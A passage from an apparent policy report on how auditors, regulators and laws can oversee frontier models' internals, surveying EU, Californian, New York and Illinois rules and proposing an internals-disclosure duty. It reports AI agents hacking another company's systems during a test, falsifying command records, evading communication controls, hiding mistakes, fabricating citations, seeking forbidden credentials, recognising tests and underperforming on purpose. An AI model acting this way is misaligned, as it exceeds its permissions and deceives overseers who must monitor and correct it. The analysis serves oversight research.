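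**The developer's own auditor** might never see the signal, because most contracts do not include access to activations. The developer's internal team would probably find it first and could decide not to mention it. An auditor that did learn of it could ask for the suppression experiment, but the developer could reply that there was no time. The auditor's right to publish would depend on its contract. METR could publish such a finding about Anthropic, subject to narrow redactions, while an evaluator in Anthropic's lowest tier would need the company's approval. Neither could delay the release; at most, they could decline to endorse it.

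**An assigned auditor** would start with the access that the public body's standards required, which should include permission to change activations. If the developer refused the experiment, the auditor would report the refusal, and the public body could penalise the company. It could also send a second auditor with a different probe, in case the first probe was detecting something else, such as an unusual prompt format. The auditor would publish a summary and give the public body the full report. Whether the release had to wait would depend on the law. If the developer needed a satisfactory report before release, the missing experiment would automatically delay the release.

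**A government inspectorate** could demand the weights or a controlled interface, run the experiment itself and order the developer to wait. It would need someone who knew to include the random direction, and such a person might be hard to keep on CAISI's current pay and budget. It might also hesitate to block a valuable product because of an ambiguous probe result. A short, fixed delay to complete a named experiment would be easier to justify than an indefinite ban, and harder for a politician to abuse. The law would have to protect the inspectorate's right to publish, or the finding could disappear as CAISI's reports did.

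**A research institute** would probably not finish within three weeks. With more time, it could test whether the same signal appears in several companies' models, find out when it arises in training and publish the method in full. It could advise a delay but not impose one. Its main contribution would probably come with the next model, when an inspector could use a test the institute had already checked.

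Under the institutions that exist in December 2026, the outcome would depend mostly on the developer. AISI might find the signal if the company gave it activations and enough time. CAISI could raise the matter with the company and other agencies but might not be allowed to tell the public. The White House could try to delay the release, with or without the experiment. If the developer's own team found the signal and didn't disclose it, probably nobody outside the company would know to ask about it.

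## What do laws and public commitments require developers to disclose about internals?

Laws and public commitments require developers to disclose very little about internals. As of December 2026, laws in three American states require developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious accidents, but none mentions activations or interpretability. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting a regulator demand access to a model. Most of what the public knows about the internals of frontier models comes from reports that developers wrote voluntarily.

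| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Signed 29 September 2026; no legal force |
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California | Six signatories |
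| What developers report | Safety framework, model report, serious incidents | Safety framework, release report, critical incidents, risks from internal use | As in California, plus registration | As in New York, plus an annual audit | Findings on safety controls |
| To whom | The AI Office | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and the DIGIT office | The public, the emergency agency and the attorney general | A committee of the company's board |
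| Who may inspect | The Commission or experts it appoints | Nobody | Nobody | An auditor the developer hires | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Internals | Architecture on request; perhaps more in an evaluation | Weights, but only their security and theft | As in California | As in California | No specific duty |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

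### The European Union's power to evaluate models

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

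The AI Office can ask for technical documentation, which must include the model's architecture and number of parameters. Anthropic withholds the architecture from the METR team working in Anthropic's offices, but if asked, it would have to show the AI Office the architecture of a model it sells in Europe. If the documents are not enough, or if a scientific panel warns of a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

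For such an evaluation, Article 92 lets the Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not name weights or activations. A developer could argue that an API is enough. The Commission could answer that nobody can suppress a model's awareness of a test through an ordinary API, so access to activations is appropriate when the evaluation concerns that awareness. It could fine a developer that refused, and in serious cases it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to test the argument.

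The Code of Practice sets out a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta declined and must show compliance another way. When signatories release a model, they send the AI Office a report with their test results and their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The Code lists activations and gradients among the things evaluators may need access to, but it does not require anyone to examine them or report the findings.

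The Code comes closest to covering model internals where it deals with changes that could affect other models too. One example it gives of relevant information is that a model's chain of thought has become harder for people to read. This disclosure is about output, but a regulator can learn from it how much of the model's reasoning monitors might miss. The public may never see it, because signatories have to publish summaries of these reports only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

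### California's SB 53

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage "catastrophic risks". The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

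When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

SB 53 gives no one the right to inspect a model or the evidence behind a summary. It defines "model weight" but uses the term only in provisions on protecting weights and on incidents in which someone steals or alters them. A developer that used interpretability in a risk assessment might mention the results in its summary, but a developer that didn't use it would not have to explain why.

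The law also bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, which might cover leaving out evidence about a model's internals. If a developer published excellent safety scores although its own probes suggested that the model recognised half the tests as tests, California's attorney general could argue that the scores were misleading without that information. But the attorney general would first have to learn about the probes. The law also excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so the developer could reply that it thought the probes were unreliable.

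An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not trigger a report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the law's narrow definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four cases:

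- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

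The attack caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so the first three cases do not apply. The fourth is closer, because some agents falsified the record of their commands and many communicated in ways OpenAI had meant to prevent. However, they were taking a hacking test at the time.

A lawyer could argue that the exception for tests does not apply, since ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking and not deception of OpenAI. The answer would then depend on whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The investigators found only small and obvious cases of falsified commands, so OpenAI would have had a fair argument that the deception did not show this. The developer also makes this judgement before any official knows about the behavior.

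Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal developers use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Hugging Face could therefore have filed a report as the victim. But the state is required to review only developers' reports, and a victim is unlikely to know what the attacking model was doing inside the developer's systems.

New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of a reportable incident almost word for word. They give developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, but the shorter deadline doesn't apply to incidents that the definition leaves out. The EU's Code has a broader list that includes serious cybersecurity breaches, with a first report due within five days. It is less clear how this applies to an unreleased model in an internal test.

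### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the original bill was stricter, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also drops the independent audits in earlier drafts.

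New York's wording still differs slightly from California's. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each kind of risk, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. Developers report to DIGIT, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and large developers must register with it and share its running costs.

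The RAISE Act's most promising provision for oversight of internals is DIGIT's power to make rules. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and the Act specifically mentions reporting after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could therefore propose a rule requiring developers to report what they learned from a model's activations, without waiting for a new law. A developer might challenge the rule, but would struggle to argue that the information is irrelevant to safety.

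DIGIT will also have some technical help from a centre at Binghamton University. New York founded the centre, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The RAISE Act does not give the centre access to closed models, so its researchers will be able to study internals only in open-weight models unless DIGIT's rules provide access or a developer agrees to it.

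### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (DLA Piper, 2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it does not require large developers to have a safety framework or an annual audit until 2028.

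The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

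The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means whether it has followed its own framework. Whether the audit covers model internals therefore depends on what the developer has written. If the developer promises to check every new model's activations for signs that it recognises tests, the auditor will need to see the results, but a promise only to "consider a range of techniques" leaves little to check. Developers therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, and a developer could pass the audit by faithfully following a weak plan.

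State officials see less than the auditor does. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and the attorney general and the state's emergency agency are entitled only to a redacted copy. Oddly, the law exempts any unredacted copies these officials hold from public records requests, although it gives them no right to obtain one.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. A first violation in any of the three states carries a fine of at most $1 million, which is about 0.003% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $30 billion. The European maximum, 3% of revenue, would be $900 million. A company that cares about its reputation may obey the state laws anyway, but a $1 million fine is unlikely to make it reveal a secret it thinks is worth more.

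### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and should prevent it from hacking other systems.
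2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

A company could use probes and other interpretability tools for the first layer, and its external auditor would then have good reason to ask how reliable those tools are. But a company could also satisfy the accord's wording by monitoring only text. The reports go to the board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to show them to the government or the public.

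The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start". The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. For now, employees or journalists can embarrass a company if they find that it has ignored the third layer, but regulators cannot fine it for breaking the accord.

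### Proposals for stricter rules, and for fewer

California dropped audits from SB 53 but has since returned to the subject. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft stronger recommendations on AI safety, Scripps News reports. The order does not require audits, but the agencies could borrow Illinois's audit provisions because the two states' laws are otherwise so similar. Hochul has also said she is looking for ways to build on the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

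Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills would require audits of frontier AI companies. A much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Disclosure about such a system would then be largely irrelevant, since nobody could lawfully build one.

A leaked draft of another federal bill would reduce the states' role. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, attributes the draft to Anthropic and strongly opposes it. He says it would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, get independent evaluations or report incidents. That would remove most of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, including New York's rule-making power and Illinois's audits, which are the two provisions most likely to cover model internals.

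The draft would let the federal government stop dangerous training, but only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and a federal court in Washington accepted it. The government would have to prove that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work. Each order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case again.

Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has a reason to want such limits, because some officials in the Trump administration are hostile to the company and could use a broad power to stop training as leverage for political concessions. But he argues that this is a reason to leave power with the states, or at least to let their attorneys general bring cases to the same court. Anthropic has defended the proposal and promised to rewrite the part that displaces state law. Wiblin says the planned changes would let states set standards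 for evaluators and regulate the existence of kill switches, but not halt a model themselves.

A single national law would still have advantages. From 2027, a developer will have 15 days to report an incident to California but 72 hours to report it to New York and Illinois, and from 2028 only Illinois will require an audit. But these differences are manageable. The three laws have nearly identical definitions, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. All three also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead. Congress could therefore set a national standard without first abolishing the state laws, as long as its rules were at least as strict.

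### What developers disclose without a legal duty

Anthropic's safety policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report argues for a conclusion about the overall danger from Anthropic's models, and outsiders can criticise the argument, as METR did in May. An argument of this kind is more useful than a list of test scores, but Anthropic decides which evidence to include.

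Some of the most specific findings about internals have also come from voluntary work. SB 53 lets a developer meet its reporting duty through a system card, but it did not require Anthropic to measure how often Claude Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested without saying so, or to publish the result. Another developer could comply without ever making this measurement.

According to Scripps News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it uses between 6% and 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task. A reader can't tell what this achieves without knowing how much of the monitoring uses activations and how much uses text, or how often each kind misses something.

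OpenAI published its own report the same week. It described six previously undisclosed incidents from the past six months, in which models concealed mistakes, fabricated a citation, looked for credentials they were not allowed to have, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments that should have been isolated. None of this behaviour obviously counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53, so the public probably would not have learned about it through disclosures required by that law.

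OpenAI also announced a framework for tracking and reporting such cases, but it still decides which ones are serious enough to report. Basu notes that a few days later *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A voluntary incident report can accurately describe what models did but omit what managers knew.

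OpenAI has described a less visible mistake, accidentally grading chains of thought, which outsiders could hardly have discovered by testing the finished model. If the grader that scores a model's attempts in reinforcement learning also has access to the model's reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns higher scores, even if nobody intended this.

The disclosure also shows how much the word "intentionally" can matter. In June, METR judged the monitoring of models' reasoning favourably, partly because companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. A company that had done so by accident could truthfully say this, but the effect on the model might be the same.

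### Draft of a reporting duty on internals

A legislature or an agency such as DIGIT could require developers to report six things about each frontier model. The report could be due when the developer releases the model, and every three months while it uses the model only internally. The examples in the table are invented.

| Subject | What the developer must report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Each analysis of weights, activations or gradients that informed a judgement about serious risk | A probe for deliberate underperformance on tests |
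| Coverage | The versions and transcripts examined, and what the analysis left out | Final version only; 1,000 test transcripts and no customer conversations |
| Error rates | How often the method misses real cases and raises false alarms, and on how many examples | Caught 7 of 10 planted cases; flagged 1% of honest transcripts |
| Negative results | Searches that found nothing, and methods that failed | Ten alarms, none confirmed; a second probe abandoned because it reacted to the word "evaluation" |
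| Use in training | Whether an internal signal or chain of thought influenced training or the choice of version, even by accident | A grader could see chains of thought in 3% of one training stage |
| Outside access | Who examined the model, what they could do, for how long and what the developer withheld | One evaluator read activations for 20 days but could not change them |

A developer that had done no such analysis would have to say so, which would be embarrassing if its competitors had filled in several pages.

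The answers are much more informative together than separately. Suppose the model deliberately underperforms in a fraction *r* of transcripts, and the probe catches a fraction *s* of these cases. The chance of finding no cases in *n* transcripts is (1 − *rs*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *r* is 3/(*ns*). If the probe caught every case, a reader who learned that it found none in 1,000 transcripts could be 95% confident that *r* was below 0.3%, or below 0.6% if the probe caught only half.

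In the invented example the probe caught 7 of 10 planted cases, which suggests a limit of about 0.4%. But ten cases are so few that the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 35%, which would raise the limit to about 0.9%. Without the coverage and the error rates, "none confirmed" would not give the reader any limit at all. (Even this calculation assumes that the planted cases resemble real ones and that the transcripts resemble real use.)

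The duty should also cover incidents that are serious but not catastrophic. A suitable trigger would be a model gaining unauthorised access to someone else's systems. This would have covered the Hugging Face attack and four cases that Anthropic disclosed voluntarily. After such an incident, the developer should have to keep a secure copy of the model that authorised investigators can run. The outside investigators of the July attack could not run the main model.

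### Would the duty survive box-ticking, secrecy and new methods?

A developer could fill in every row of the table with one useless probe that took little effort to build. Requiring a particular method would not solve this, because companies would do the version that took the least effort. A better rule would make the developer explain which conclusions in its risk assessment depend on the analysis. If none do, readers will know to give the analysis little weight. An auditor could also repeat one analysis, chosen at random, on a model with planted faults.

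An earlier version of California's SB 53 shows how a disclosure law can set a low standard. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that it did "not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans. Developers only had to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. The proposed duty has the same weakness, since it requires developers to disclose facts but sets no pass mark. But a pass mark might be worse, because developers would choose the tests they expected to pass. With disclosure, customers, researchers and regulators could at least compare numbers from several companies.

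Deciding which analyses to include would also be difficult. An interpretability team may run hundreds of small experiments in a month, too many for a useful report. If the duty covers only work that informed a risk judgement, a company could leave out an inconvenient result by labelling it "exploratory". The rule should therefore also cover any result that a researcher raised with the people deciding on a release. This would give whistleblowers a record to point to, though managers might then discourage researchers from raising such results.

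Companies may also stop looking for problems they would have to report. The requirement to admit that no analysis took place helps prevent this, as would protection for companies that report a worrying signal in good faith and later find that it was a false alarm. The state laws already excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, and the same principle could apply here, though it should not protect a company that found a problem and hid it.

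Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because most of these entries, such as a single number for an error rate, reveal little that a competitor could use. Some details do need protection. The position of a probe might reveal part of the architecture, and a list of neurons could help someone who stole the model restore hazardous knowledge. The developer could give these details to a regulator or auditor and leave them out of the public version.

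The entry on training will cause the most disagreement, since developers guard their training methods closely. All three state laws let developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe the kind of information they removed and explain why. The duty should let a developer withhold how it used an internal signal in training, but require it to disclose whether it did. Knowing that a developer used the signal is often enough for a reader to conclude that a clean scan means less than it appears to.

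Public reports should also name the developer. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the law requires its information to be anonymized and aggregated. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to remove nearly everything of interest to prevent readers from identifying them. An average error rate across six companies also wouldn't help someone who wanted to know about one model.

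The law could cover any analysis that uses a model's weights, activations or gradients, and let an agency revise the reporting form each year. New York's rule-making power would suit this better than California's system, in which the Department of Technology reviews the main definitions in the state's law annually but can only recommend changes. The law should not name today's methods. If a legislature in 2024 had required developers to report how many features their sparse autoencoders found, companies would still be filing those counts after their own researchers had moved on.

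Annual revisions would make it harder to see whether methods were improving. An agency could keep one measure constant by asking every developer to look for faults in the same set of test models, letting each choose its own methods. Developers would gradually learn what those faults were, so the agency would have to replace some of the models every year. If it replaced a quarter of them, it could still compare results on the rest with the year before.
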